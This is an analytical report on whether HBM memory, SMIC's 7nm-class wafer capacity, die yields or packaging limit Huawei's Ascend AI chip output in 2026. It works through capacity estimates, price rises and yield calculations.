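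CXMT has ample wafer capacity overall. Patel and colleagues put its total in 2025 at a little over 250,000 wafers a month and thought China could make tens of millions of HBM stacks with less than half of its memory capacity. But CXMT had not installed the equipment needed to convert ordinary lines to HBM. Export controls covered some of that equipment, though Japanese companies could still supply machines for the vertical connections through each stack. HBM could become much more plentiful within a year or two of CXMT getting the tools and raising its yield, which would help Huawei more in 2027 than in 2026.

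Downing reported in late November that no Chinese maker yet had HBM in volume, which makes a million Chinese-made stacks in finished 950DTs by December seem unlikely. Xu's statement in September that 950DT systems would ship at scale around the end of the year or early in 2027 also casts doubt on that total. Unless Huawei's undisclosed supplier is doing much better than CXMT, the estimate of 240,000 950DTs with Chinese memory is probably too high for 2026. This strengthens the case that HBM limits output of this particular chip.

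Popa also relayed the most direct statement on the question, from Reuters' sources, who said that Chinese AI chipmakers could not get enough advanced memory to raise output. A report from early November makes a similar shortage at Huawei more likely. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) cites The Information's finding that Huawei was telling some clients to find their own HBM. If Huawei were short only of dies, memory supplied by customers would not raise its output. If the arrangement covers chips due in 2026, it is good evidence that Huawei has dies but lacks the memory to go with them. Huawei could also be shifting the cost and legal risk of buying on the grey market to its customers.

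### The price rises of September 2026

On 10 September Reuters reported that Huawei and other Chinese AI chipmakers had sharply raised their prices. Three people familiar with the matter blamed the soaring cost of HBM. They said that Chinese companies had relied increasingly on grey-market HBM since the US tightened its controls in December 2024, and that it typically costs several times what buyers elsewhere pay. Huawei did not respond to Reuters' request for comment.

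| Card | Earlier price | Price in September | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950DT | Quoted in July, amount not given | Above 250,000 yuan ($37,255) | 20–50% |
| 950PR | About 60,000 yuan in January | Above 80,000 yuan | About 30% |
| 910C | About 90,000 yuan in January | Above 110,000 yuan | About 22% |

The 22 per cent increase for the 910C comes from comparing its two prices; the sources gave the other increases. The 950DT price was a quotation for a card that Huawei was not yet selling in volume, and the size of the increase depended on the contract terms.

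Huawei's price rise of 20 to 50 per cent, to 250,000 yuan, added about 42,000 to 83,000 yuan ($6,200 to $12,400) in two months. If memory alone accounted for this on a 144 GB card, its cost rose by roughly $43 to $86 per GB. Epoch AI assumed a total price of only $15 per GB for smuggled HBM, which it called very conservative. Memory prices could have risen that much in a grey market where supply is drying up, but Huawei may equally have raised its margin because customers had few alternatives.

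Bloomberg's sources gave more weight to demand. They said Huawei was able to raise the price of its most powerful accelerator by about 60 per cent over the summer because demand exceeded supply, according to *Huawei raised prices for its most powerful AI chip by 60%*, on the Ukrainian site Kurs. Both accounts could be true, since higher costs and excess demand are each a reason to raise prices.

HBM costs may explain a good deal of the 950DT's price increase, but they are a poor explanation for the increases on the two older chips. The 950PR probably contains no HBM, yet its price rose by a larger percentage than that of the 910C, which does. Tom's Hardware had already reported in May that the 950PR cost about 20 per cent more because of demand, after the Chinese AI company DeepSeek released a model designed to run well on Ascend chips. Much of the 910C's memory probably came from stacks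 that Huawei had bought before the controls, so the current price of HBM needn't have raised the cost of making it.

Cambricon and two smaller designers, MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX, raised their prices at about the same time. This suggests an industry-wide shortage, but HBM and SMIC's 7nm-class capacity are both scarce across the industry, so the timing doesn't show which one explains the increases.

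### Eric Xu's account of the shortage

Eric Xu's answers to journalists at Huawei Connect on 17 September pointed towards shortages of memory and optical modules. In the transcript published by 虎嗅网, a journalist asked specifically about the Ascend's manufacturing process and capacity, but Xu answered about the industry worldwide, saying that no part of it had prepared for such a surge in AI. He said memory and optical modules commanded high prices because they were scarce, not because the products were especially good. He expected supply to catch up with demand only around 2029, perhaps later in China.

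Xu said Huawei was already supplying Ascend chips in large quantities by the standards of its older telecoms and computing businesses, but he thought the amount was still very small compared with demand for AI infrastructure. Meeting that demand would depend on the whole Chinese industry, according to 凤凰网.

Xu's answer is good evidence that memory and optical modules are scarce, but weak evidence that wafers are not. He had reasons to blame a worldwide shortage, which reflects less badly on Huawei than one caused by American sanctions or a supplier's poor yields, and suggests to customers that they would do no better elsewhere. Talking about SMIC's 7nm-class lines could also bring SMIC unwelcome attention in Washington. He did not say that SMIC had spare capacity, and the "value chain" that he wanted to expand faster includes foundries as well as memory makers.

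Optical modules affect systems more than individual chips. A shortage could delay a 950DT SuperPoD and the revenue from it, but a customer who buys a few 950PR cards for an ordinary server doesn't need the SuperPoD's optical network. Huawei also makes optical modules itself, so it has more control over them than over memory. HiSilicon's Liao Heng said that Huawei's newest module, Hi-ONE, would soon enter mass production. Neither man said how many Ascend systems, if any, were waiting for optical parts.

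Packaging could also limit output. Epoch AI regards it as one of China's strengths, because companies such as JCET and Tongfu have packaged chips for foreign chipmakers for decades. But packaging failures worsen the memory shortage. If one 910C in five fails in packaging, Huawei uses ten stacks of HBM for each working chip instead of eight, and the 13 million foreign stacks would make 1.3 million 910Cs rather than 1.6 million.

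### Whether memory runs out before wafers

Supporters of the SMIC view can accept nearly all of this evidence and still reject the conclusion. Expensive memory raises the cost of a chip, but it limits the number of chips only if Huawei can't buy more at a price its customers will pay. Suppose a 950DT sells for $37,000 and grey-market HBM for it costs $10,000. Huawei would have good reason to keep buying, and if more HBM were available at that price, another part would limit its output. The September price rises are consistent with this situation. There is stronger evidence for a memory limit in the statement that chipmakers could not get enough memory to raise output and the report of clients finding their own HBM, because both concern quantity.

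Epoch AI's model also leaves the question open, because it assumes that HBM is the binding limit on chips made with Chinese memory through 2028. Epoch notes in a footnote that logic dies or advanced packaging might run out first, which would make its figures upper bounds. Its estimate of 1.5 million chips is therefore the number Huawei could make if it had enough dies, most of which SMIC would have to produce.

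Die supply matters much more with the 950PR than it did in the original forecast. Patel and colleagues estimated that Huawei would have enough domestic HBM for at most 300,000 910Cs but enough dies for more than 5 million, which is over 10 million dies. Memory would still have been the tighter limit if SMIC had produced a tenth of that. But a tenth is only about a million dies, and Huawei needs 1.5 million for the 950PR alone. The full mix of 1.5 million chips takes about 3 million dies, some of them from the TSMC die bank. With the 950PR included, memory is the tighter limit only if SMIC's output is at least a quarter to a third of the SemiAnalysis estimate.

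Demand for the 950PR is also a problem for the memory view. By September Xu was saying that few were on the market, and the price had risen about 30 per cent since January. If the chip needs no HBM and SMIC had dies to spare, Huawei could have made and sold more 950PRs, so something other than an HBM shortage must have stopped it. A shortage of SMIC wafers is an obvious candidate, but a shortage of ordinary memory or packaging capacity would have had the same effect. Huawei could also have been slow to respond, because it would have had to order the extra wafers months earlier.

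The evidence favours HBM as the limit on 950DT output in late 2026. The 910C needs both foreign memory from a shrinking stock and large dies that TSMC no longer supplies, and either could run out first. SMIC's wafers matter most for the 950PR, which accounts for about half of the Ascend chips that Huawei expected to ship in 2026.

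## How many advanced wafers SMIC makes and who gets them

Huawei's plan for 750,000 950PRs requires at least 1.5 million good logic dies, and SMIC's 7nm-class lines are the only proven source of them. SMIC doesn't publish the output of these lines. The nearest official figure covers all chips made with FinFETs, transistors with a fin-shaped channel that SMIC uses at 14nm and below. SMIC's 2020 annual report put installed FinFET capacity at 15,000 wafers. CnTechPost (2021) reported that co-CEO Zhao Haijun gave the same number as a monthly rate in August 2021 and said this capacity was already in short supply. The 15,000 included 14nm chips, so 7nm-class capacity was smaller.

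SMIC stopped reporting FinFET's contribution to sales in the second quarter of 2020 and its breakdown of revenue by process generation in early 2022, according to DIGITIMES. The last official number for its advanced lines is therefore more than five years old.

### Estimates of SMIC's advanced capacity

Outsiders estimate SMIC's capacity from things it can't easily hide, such as how much equipment foreign suppliers sell to China and the construction of new factory buildings. They also make assumptions about how many wafers a full set of machines can process. Some talk to suppliers, or take finished chips apart to see which process SMIC used.

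Chipmaking equipment may not go into use until long after a company buys it. Patel and colleagues noted that Japan and the Netherlands often follow new American controls about six months late, if at all, and that Chinese companies use the gap to order years' worth of equipment. In February 2026, Zhao, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *China to increase leading-edge chip output by 5x in two years*, said SMIC had bought some key equipment early but still lacked the supporting equipment, so some of its purchases might not become production lines that year.

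The lowest estimate, fewer than 20,000 wafers nationally, comes from sources cited by the Japanese newspaper Nikkei, according to TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026). The highest is a target in *华为43%，寒武11%*, a July column on the Chinese business site TMTPost.

| Source | Date | What the figure covers | Wafers per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao, in CnTechPost | August 2021 | SMIC, 14nm and below | 15,000 |
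| Patel and colleagues | September 2025 | SMIC, 7nm and below | 45,000 at the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026, 80,000 in 2027 |
| Nikkei's sources, in TrendForce | February 2026 | All of China, 7nm and 5nm class | Fewer than 20,000 |
| UBS, in Tom's Hardware | February 2026 | Several companies, 22/28nm and below | 30,000–50,000 for 2025, 50,000–60,000 or more for 2026 |
| TMTPost | July 2026 | SMIC's N+2 process | Target of 70,000 by the end of 2026 |

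The UBS range is the least useful for Ascend chips because it includes older processes and other companies' factories. Tom's Hardware repeated it in May in a passage about SMIC, without naming UBS. The range may also refer to yearly additions rather than total capacity. UBS wrote that "combined capacity expansion" could be 50,000 to 60,000 wafers a month in 2026, from 30,000 to 50,000 in 2025, and reported a Chinese target of 150,000 to 160,000 by the end of 2027. If the figures are yearly additions, factories would add 80,000 to 110,000 across 2025 and 2026 and could reach the target at about the same pace. If they are totals, capacity would have to grow by about 100,000 in 2027 alone.

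The more important disagreement is between Nikkei's sources and Patel and colleagues, whose figure for SMIC alone is more than twice what Nikkei reported for all of China. Part of the gap may be the difference between output and capacity. A new line counts towards capacity once its machines are installed, but it may produce well below that capacity for months while engineers fix problems. Patel and colleagues called their estimate conservative. Neither source published enough detail to show which figure is more accurate.

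SMIC's company-wide figures provide a rough check on the growth forecasts. Zhao said in February that SMIC would add about 40,000 12-inch wafers a month during 2026, for all kinds of chips. Newswav's *SMIC to add wafer capacity to meet strong chip demand* gave its capacity at the end of 2025 as 1.06 million 8-inch equivalents. By the third quarter, capacity had grown by about 25,000 12-inch wafers. Going from 45,000 advanced wafers to 60,000, as Patel and colleagues forecast, would take 15,000 of the planned 40,000, a large but possible share. Reaching 70,000 would take 25,000, as much as SMIC had added for all kinds of chips by September. SMIC could also convert older lines to 7nm-class work.

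The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that SMIC intended to double its output of 7nm processors in 2026, according to RCR Wireless News' *China aims to triple AI chip output* (2025). This plan fits Nikkei's lower figure of 20,000 wafers better than the figure of 45,000, unless SMIC expected much of the increase to come from better yields. Doubling from 20,000 would require half the new capacity SMIC planned for the whole company, while doubling from 45,000 would require more than all of it.

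### Huawei's share of the wafers

The Financial Times reported that Huawei is SMIC's biggest customer, but neither company publishes how many wafers Huawei gets. The most specific figure comes from the TMTPost column, written under a pen name, which put Huawei's allocation at 15,000 wafers a month, or 43 per cent of SMIC's N+2 capacity, under a five-year contract.

These numbers don't fit the column's own total of 70,000, because 15,000 is 21 per cent of that, not 43 per cent. A 43 per cent share would mean a total of about 35,000, which the column's figures for Cambricon (3,000 to 4,000 wafers, or 9 to 11 per cent) also imply. Elsewhere the author gave Cambricon 14 per cent. He named no source for any of these shares.

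The numbers may come from old SMIC announcements. In May 2020 the company planned to expand SMIC South, the subsidiary that runs its most advanced lines, from 6,000 to 35,000 wafers a month at 14nm and below, as Finet reported. By the end of that year it had installed FinFET capacity of 15,000 wafers a month, which is 43 per cent of 35,000. If the 43 per cent came from these figures, it would measure how much of its planned capacity SMIC had installed, not Huawei's share. The match could be a coincidence, but without a source the column is poor evidence of Huawei's share. Even if the 15,000 is right, it isn't all for Ascend, since SMIC also makes all of Huawei's phone and server processors, according to the column.

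Patel and colleagues instead estimated how many wafers Ascend would need. In their baseline scenario, it needed at most 20,000 a month, and they thought a single-digit percentage of SMIC's capacity could be enough for more than a million dies. They wrote that SMIC was then giving Ascend a fairly small share because phone processors, with their smaller dies, made better business sense. They thought Huawei could raise Ascend output just by getting a larger share of SMIC's existing capacity.

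Their argument depends on the high estimate of capacity. The 20,000 wafers Ascend needs are less than half of that estimate of 45,000, which would leave plenty for phones and other customers. But if Nikkei's sources were right, the whole country was making fewer than 20,000 in February 2026, and SMIC could not have met Ascend's needs even by turning away every other customer.

### What competes for Huawei's wafers

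Huawei's phones compete directly with its AI chips for SMIC's wafers. Ahmad and Wagner took apart the Kirin 9030, the processor in Huawei's flagship phones, and found that SMIC makes it on N+3 (*Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, 2026). Tom's Hardware reports that the Ascend 950PR uses the same process.

Epoch AI puts Huawei's phone shipments in the tens of millions. A wafer might yield 300 good phone processors of about 140 mm² each. If Huawei needs 30 million of these advanced processors a year, its phones would take 100,000 wafers a year, or a little over 8,000 a month. The processor for the 2026 Mate 90 could need more silicon, because Huawei stacks part of the chip's circuitry in two layers.

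Patel and colleagues saw little strategic reason for Huawei to use scarce wafers for phones. Other Chinese phone makers, such as Xiaomi and Oppo, can still buy processors from TSMC, so China would not run out of phones. But Huawei has had no access to TSMC since 2020. It turned to the main alternative, Qualcomm processors, for its flagship phones, but export controls limited these to 4G, as Ahmad and Wagner recount. Moving wafers from Kirin to Ascend would therefore probably reduce Huawei's phone sales.

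SMIC's results give little sign that a weak phone market freed up many wafers. Smartphones' share of revenue fell from 25.2 to 16.9 per cent in the year to the second quarter, according to Huxiu's *中芯国际净利暴涨2.6倍，被卡脖子照样闷声发财* (2026), which attributes lower phone shipments to expensive memory. But total revenue rose 36.1 per cent over the same period, so most of the drop in share came from growth elsewhere, and SMIC's phone revenue fell by only about 9 per cent.

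Huawei's server and networking chips may take few of SMIC's wafers for now. Patel and colleagues believe that Huawei has used shell companies to get TSMC to make its server processor and the switches for its AI systems, which would contradict the TMTPost column. If they are right, stricter enforcement against those companies could reduce Ascend output by forcing Huawei to move these chips to SMIC.

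The other demand for SMIC's capacity comes from rival chip designers. Epoch AI notes that Cambricon, Biren, Baidu and Alibaba are all increasing production of their own AI chips. The TMTPost columnist wrote that Baidu's chip company, Kunlunxin, was moving production from Samsung to SMIC, which would give SMIC another customer to supply from the same number of wafers. According to Ma, Zhao said in November that demand from Chinese customers had grown faster than average and that SMIC had changed its allocation to suit them. That change gives Huawei no advantage over Cambricon or Baidu, which are also Chinese.

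### How much of the TSMC die bank was left

Huawei needed fewer wafers from SMIC for the 910C because it had a stock of dies from TSMC. According to Epoch AI, Huawei bought about $500 million of 7nm wafers in 2024 through a shell company, Sophgo. Patel and colleagues expected the stock of more than 2.9 million dies to last until about June 2026, and Epoch AI assumes Huawei will have used it up by the end of that year.

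Patel and colleagues estimated that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024, mostly single-die 910Bs, and would ship 805,000 in 2025, including 653,000 two-die 910Cs. Those chips contain about 2 million dies. If TSMC made all of them, Huawei would have started 2026 with roughly 900,000 TSMC dies left, enough for 450,000 910Cs before any packaging losses.

Packaging losses reduce this considerably. If one chip in five failed, as Epoch AI assumes, Huawei used almost 2.5 million dies to make the same number of working chips. The remaining 440,000 or so would yield fewer than 180,000 working 910Cs, well short of the 430,000 that Epoch AI expects for 2026, and SMIC would have to supply the dies for the rest. But any dies that SMIC supplied before 2026 would have left more of the TSMC stock unused, and Patel and colleagues thought that SMIC was making a great many by 2025. The TSMC stock could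 therefore supply anywhere from a minority to nearly all of the 910Cs in Epoch AI's estimate.

### Factories outside SMIC's current lines

Huawei may also get wafers from new plants. TrendForce's *China Reportedly to Triple AI Chip Output Next Year* (2025) cites an August 2025 Financial Times report that a factory dedicated to Huawei's AI chips would start production by the end of that year, and two more in 2026. At full production, the three together could produce more than SMIC's comparable lines did at the time of the report. The newspaper's sources did not make clear who would own the plants, and Huawei denied planning any factories of its own.

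Patel and colleagues believe that Huawei owns and runs the plants. They estimated that Huawei's factory network spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, up 27 per cent in a year, which made Huawei the world's fourth-largest buyer. They also noted that SiCarrier, a toolmaker they say Huawei created to copy foreign machines, had recently raised $2.8 billion. Spending on this scale makes it likely that Huawei is building real production capacity, but it doesn't show when the factories will produce good Ascend dies.

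There is little sign that plants linked to Huawei became a large source of 7nm-class chips in time for 2026. In February Tom's Hardware still described SMIC as the only company in China that could make them. It said two companies with links to Huawei, PengXinWei and Dongguan Guangmao, were building pilot lines, which engineers use to develop a process before mass production. In May it wrote that Huawei "is adding" two dedicated plants, and in August James again called SMIC the country's only 7nm-class foundry. Huawei has good reason to keep a working factory secret, so the lack of reports doesn't prove that there isn't one. But Eric Xu's complaint in September that suppliers were expanding too slowly would be odd if a large new source had just opened.

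Hua Hong is also starting 7nm production and would reach several thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026, according to Reuters' sources cited in heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*. The article doesn't name any customers. Huawei could be an early one, since it has helped Hua Hong with its newer processes, according to Nikkei, but a line that only reaches this rate at the end of the year can add very little to chip output in 2026.

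### Expansion goals and the wafers that count for 2026

The largest numbers in reports on China's advanced chips are goals. Nikkei's sources said China wanted to go from fewer than 20,000 wafers a month to 100,000 within one to two years, and that Beijing had a more ambitious target of adding another 500,000 by 2030. Both goals are national and include Hua Hong and companies linked to Huawei as well as SMIC, although Tom's Hardware later presented them as goals for SMIC. The additional 500,000 is slightly more than SMIC's total capacity for all kinds of chips in the second quarter of 2026.

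Even the nearer goal looks difficult. Going from 20,000 to 100,000 in two years means adding 40,000 a year, as much as SMIC planned to add in 2026 across all its processes. SMIC would have to devote all its growth to 7nm-class lines, or other companies with little experience making such chips would have to supply much of the increase.

The Chinese state is helping to fund the plans. On 29 December 2025, SMIC announced that it and several state-backed funds would invest $7.8 billion in SMIC South, according to Trivium China's *SMIC to expand 7nm capacity* (2026). Zhitong Finance's *SMIC Southern's registered capital will increase to US$10.077.3 billion* (2025) reported that the subsidiary's registered capital would rise from $6.5 billion to about $10.08 billion. SMIC usually takes 16 months from building a line to releasing it for production, so a line started with this money would be ready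 around the end of April 2027. Some of the money may have gone to lines already under construction, which could open sooner.

JP Morgan estimates that a chip takes about eight months to go from wafer start to finished package, so Ascend chips finished in 2026 start as wafers between about May 2025 and April 2026. SMIC's capacity at the end of 2026 therefore has almost no effect on this year's output. The relevant figure from Patel and colleagues is 45,000 for the end of 2025, and Nikkei's figure of fewer than 20,000 also dates from this period.

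These two figures give a rough range for the number of wafers that went to Ascend. In the low case, SMIC made 20,000 advanced wafers a month, of which Huawei's phones took about 8,000 and rival designers took 4,000, roughly what TMTPost reported for Cambricon alone. That would leave about 8,000 a month for Ascend, or fewer if the other designers got more. In the high case, SMIC made 45,000 a month and gave Ascend the full 20,000 that Patel and colleagues thought it could need. Ascend would have received about 100,000 to 240,000 wafers over the relevant twelve months.

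## How many good chips a wafer gives, and how long they take

If SMIC used between 100,000 and 240,000 wafers for Ascend chips for 2026, the number of working dies per wafer determines whether that was too few or more than enough. That number depends on the die's size and how many defects SMIC's process leaves. SMIC publishes no yields for its 7nm-class lines, so the available figures come from banks, newspapers' sources and analysts who cut chips open.

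### Printing 7nm-class circuits without EUV

An immersion DUV machine can print parallel lines about 80 nm apart in one exposure. Ahmad and Wagner found in their teardown of Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor that the finest wires in N+3, SMIC's newest process, are 32.5 nm apart. To print lines this close together, SMIC prints temporary ridges, coats them with a thin film, and etches the film off the flat surfaces so that it remains only on the sides of the ridges. It then removes the ridges, leaving two thin walls where each one stood, which gives twice as many lines at half the spacing. Doing this twice gives four times as many lines at a quarter of the original spacing. The teardown suggests that SMIC forms the fins of its transistors this way, starting with ridges 128 nm apart and ending with fins 32 nm apart.

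This method makes only long, unbroken lines, so SMIC needs further exposures to cut them into separate wires. It must position each cut very precisely, because a misplaced cut can damage the next wire. The lines also vary in width. In the Kirin 9030's finest wiring layer, Ahmad and Wagner measured widths alternating between 21.5 and 24 nm.

The losses from these extra steps compound. If 20 of them each spoiled 1 per cent of the dies, 82 per cent would survive.

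N+3 needs more of this work than its predecessor, N+2. SMIC was already using N+2 in 2023, when TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart, found it in the Kirin 9000s. Ahmad and Wagner's measurements imply that the finest wires in N+2 are about 40 nm apart, which SMIC can reach by doubling the lines once. N+3 needs a second doubling, but the same circuit takes up roughly 18 per cent less area. N+3 fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, slightly more than TSMC's N6, an older process that uses EUV for some layers. According to Ahmad and Wagner, SMIC gets this density by accepting more complexity, lower power efficiency and less control over the process.

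### Whether the 950PR uses N+2 or N+3

Tom's Hardware and Epoch AI both say SMIC makes the 950PR's logic dies on N+3, but neither bases this on a teardown of the chip.

Other analysts have doubted that N+3 suits such chips. In April 2025 TrendForce (2025) relayed an article in the Taiwanese newspaper Commercial Times about a rumoured Huawei AI chip, the Ascend 920, that SMIC would make on N+3. The newspaper expected the repeated patterning to lower yield and efficiency, making it hard to match American chips on cost. TechInsights went further in *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026), published in March. It judged that N+3 would not be viable for data-centre AI chips because the process was new and the dies were much larger than a phone processor's, but that China might carry on anyway out of national pride.

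These are reasons to expect a low yield on N+3, but they don't show that Huawei used N+2. The author of the July column in TMTPost calls N+2 the only line in China that can mass-produce AI chips, but names no source. N+3 is therefore the better-supported answer for the 950PR. For the 910C, Tsai and Li, in *Huawei Ascend 910C reportedly hits 40% yield, turns profitable*, cite a Financial Times report that SMIC makes the chip on N+2. Most published yield estimates are for the 910C or other N+2 chips, so they are only a rough guide to the 950PR.

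### Dies per wafer and yield

A standard formula gives the approximate number of whole dies on a wafer:

dies per wafer ≈ πd²/4S − πd/√(2S)

Here d is the wafer's diameter and S is the area of one die. The first term divides the area of the wafer by the area of a die, and the second subtracts the incomplete dies around the edge. A 300 mm wafer has room for about 106 dies of 665 mm² by area alone, but about 26 are lost at the edge, which leaves 80. According to Zafar's *Morgan Stanley Guts SMIC’s Huawei AI GPU Revenue By More Than 50%*, Morgan Stanley used almost the same number, 78, for the die in the 910B and 910C.

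The simplest formula for yield is:

yield ≈ e^(−SD)

D is the number of defects per square centimetre, and S is the die area, here in square centimetres. The formula gives the chance that a die has no defects if defects fall on the wafer at random. With 0.14 defects per cm², a 665 mm² die has a yield of 39 per cent, so a wafer gives about 31 good dies.

The defect density of 0.14 is an assumption, but the resulting yield is close to the figure the Financial Times reported for the 910C in February 2025. Other estimates are lower. Saleem's *Mizuho* gives Mizuho bank's estimate of about 30 per cent for the 910 series, and Morgan Stanley also expected 30 per cent for 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026* cites a Bloomberg report of about 20 per cent for the largest dies of Cambricon, a rival Chinese designer that also uses N+2. The last column of the table gives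 the defect density that each yield would imply on a 665 mm² die.

| Source | Date | What the estimate covers | Yield | Implied defects per cm² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial Times, in Tsai and Li | February 2025 | 910C | Nearly 40%, with a target of 60% | 0.14 |
| Mizuho, in Saleem | 2025 | 910 series | About 30% | 0.18 |
| Morgan Stanley, in Zafar | 2025 | 910B die | 30% in 2025, 70% by 2027 | 0.18, falling to 0.05 |
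| Bloomberg, in Tom's Hardware | Late 2025 | Cambricon's largest dies | About 20% | 0.24, if the dies are as large as Huawei's |
| TMTPost | July 2026 | N+2 in 2025 | Just over 50% | 0.10 |

The sources may define yield differently. The formula assumes that any defect ruins the die, but designers often put spare cores on a large die so that it can still be sold with a faulty core switched off. A company that counts these dies as good will report a higher yield from the same wafers.

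The 950's die is 400 mm², 40 per cent smaller than the 910C's, and about 143 fit on a wafer. At the defect density that gives a 40 per cent yield on the 910C's die, 58 per cent of the 950's dies would work. A wafer would then give 83 good dies, 2.6 times the 910C's 32. This assumes that N+3 has a defect density no higher than N+2's.

### Why phone chips are a poor guide to yield

The Kirin 9030 shows that SMIC can make N+3 chips good enough to sell. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) identified the process in the Mate 80 Pro Max in December, and Ahmad and Wagner examined it in detail six months later. But a teardown uses a chip from a retail phone, which has already passed its tests. Analysts can measure how fine the chip's wires are, but they can't tell how many other dies SMIC discarded.

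A range of possible Kirin yields implies a wider range for the Ascend. The Ascend 950's die is almost three times as large as the Kirin 9030's, which measures about 140 mm². If 90 per cent of Kirin dies worked, the formula would give a yield of 74 per cent for the Ascend die. If 60 per cent worked, it would give only 23 per cent. Either Kirin yield could be good enough for a profitable flagship phone, but the lower one would leave Huawei with less than a third as many working AI dies from each wafer.

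In a similar example, Epoch AI assumed a 70 per cent yield for the older Kirin 9020, which measures 137 mm², and calculated a 12 per cent yield for an 800 mm² die. The same assumption gives about 35 per cent for a 400 mm² die, which is low by TSMC's standards but high enough for Huawei to make the chip in quantity. The strength of TechInsights' objection to N+3 therefore depends largely on the size of the AI die, and Huawei avoided the worst case by splitting the 950's logic into two dies. TechInsights considered this approach in May in *The $100 Billion Question* (2026), which examined whether more SMIC wafers and advanced packaging could make up for the limits of the process.

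### Wafers needed for 750,000 chips

Huawei's reported plan for 750,000 950PRs needs 1.5 million working logic dies if each chip has two. If those dies were as large as the 910C's and 40 per cent of them worked, SMIC would have to process about 47,000 wafers in the year, or 3,900 a month. If only 20 per cent worked, it would have to process 7,800 a month.

The smaller die reduces these numbers, but packaging losses raise them again. Epoch AI assumes that 80 per cent of assemblies survive packaging, and the table uses that figure. Wccftech's *China’s Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions* relayed a figure of roughly 75 per cent for the 910C, which the American think tank CSIS got from industry sources. No one has published a packaging yield for the 950PR, which may be easier to assemble if it has no HBM.

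| Yield on a 400 mm² die | Good dies per wafer | Wafers a month, no packaging losses | Wafers a month, a fifth lost in packaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 29 | 4,400 | 5,500 |
| 40% | 57 | 2,200 | 2,700 |
| 58% | 83 | 1,500 | 1,900 |

If the 950PR had only one 400 mm² die, the wafer figures in the table would be half as large. Before the chip's release, the investor newsletter Convequity wrote in *Huawei Ascend AI Chip Roadmap & System level performance data* that it seemed to have a single compute die. Epoch AI has better evidence for two, though it is not conclusive. The purported photograph of the 950PR shows two compute dies in the centre, with what look like input and output dies beside them.

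A single-die 950PR would not necessarily need fewer wafers, because Convequity expected the one die to do the work of two. If it measured 800 mm², as much as the two smaller dies combined, only 65 would fit on a wafer. About a third of those would work at the defect density behind the 58 per cent row, giving 22 chips per wafer. A design with two 400 mm² dies would give 41, because each defect spoils half as much silicon and the factory can discard bad dies before packaging. Before packaging losses, making 750,000 chips a year would take about 35,000 wafers with the large die, nearly twice as many as with the two-die design.

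### The reports of 1.6 million dies and 2.6 million chips

Bloomberg's September 2025 report of up to 1.6 million Ascend dies in 2026 features the 910C most prominently. Producing 1.6 million working dies of the 910C's size would take 50,000 wafers, or about 4,200 a month, if 40 per cent of the dies made worked. If 20 per cent worked, it would take 8,300 a month.

But SMIC did not have to make all of them. According to IEEE ComSoc, Bloomberg's sources said the total included dies already in stock and depended on Huawei's own yield estimates. If Huawei entered 2026 with 440,000 to 900,000 dies left from TSMC, SMIC had to make only 700,000 to 1.16 million. At 40 per cent yield, that would take 1,800 to 3,000 wafers a month.

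The later plan for 750,000 950PRs requires 1.5 million good dies for one product alone, almost as many as Bloomberg's total of 1.6 million, but it may need no more wafers. Even if only 20 per cent of the 950's dies worked, the plan would take about 52,000 wafers, close to the 50,000 that Bloomberg's total would take if 40 per cent worked. Huawei could therefore have raised its chip target without getting many more wafers from SMIC.

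The TMTPost column's total of 2.6 million Chinese AI chips in 2026 doesn't fit its own figures. The column derives the total from SMIC's target of 70,000 N+2 wafers a month, or 840,000 over a full year, which works out to about three chips per wafer. With two large dies in each chip, only 8 per cent of the dies would be good, but the column puts the yield at just over 50 per cent. At 50 per cent, those wafers would make nearly 17 million two-die chips.

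Part of the difference could come from counting a year-end target as if SMIC had met it since January, and some of the wafers go to phone processors. But at 50 per cent yield, 2.6 million chips need only about 11,000 wafers a month, less than a sixth of the line's capacity. The 2.6 million figure may come from another source, but it is unreliable as a calculation from the number of wafers SMIC makes.

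Patel and colleagues made a smaller error in the opposite direction when they wrote that 20,000 wafers a month would produce millions of Ascend dies per month. Even if every die worked, 20,000 wafers could give only 1.6 million dies of the 910C's size. At 40 per cent yield they would give 640,000 working dies a month, or 7.7 million a year, so the claim makes sense only as a yearly figure.

### Why chips could still be short

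In most of these calculations, Huawei needs far fewer wafers than the 8,000 to 20,000 a month that SMIC could have spared for Ascend. At 40 per cent yield, for example, the 950PR needs about 2,700 wafers a month. Yet both the 910C and the 950PR were scarce by September, so something must have reduced supply by much more than these simple calculations allow for.

Packaging losses are too small to explain the gap. If a quarter of assemblies fail, Huawei needs a third more dies, not three times as many. An HBM shortage could explain low output of 910Cs and 950DTs, but probably not of 950PRs.

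Lower yield could matter much more, especially since Huawei makes other chips besides the 950PR. Epoch AI estimates a mix of 1.5 million chips for 2026, which would take about 2.7 million small dies and 1.1 million large ones after allowing for packaging losses. To make all those dies, SMIC would need an average yield of about 32 per cent from 100,000 wafers, or 13 per cent from 240,000. If the stock of TSMC dies supplied every 910C, the required yield from 100,000 wafers would fall to 19 per cent.

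Reported yields range from 20 to just over 50 per cent. SMIC could make the whole mix from 240,000 wafers even at a 20 per cent yield. If it had only 100,000 wafers, it would fall short at 20 or 30 per cent unless the TSMC stock supplied many of the 910Cs. So logic dies could limit Ascend output for the year as a whole if the low estimate of SMIC's capacity is right and N+3 yields poorly on large dies, but poor yield alone would probably not limit it.

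Huawei may also get fewer than 8,000 wafers a month. JP Morgan forecast in 2025 that Huawei would get 600,000 to 650,000 dies from Chinese factories that year and 800,000 to 850,000 in 2026, according to 3DTested's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs*. The forecast counts dies of about 700 mm², before packaging. At a 40 per cent yield, Huawei would need only about 2,300 wafers a month to get the number of dies forecast for 2026. If it got 8,000 wafers a month, the same output would imply a yield of about 11 per cent, which is lower than any published estimate.

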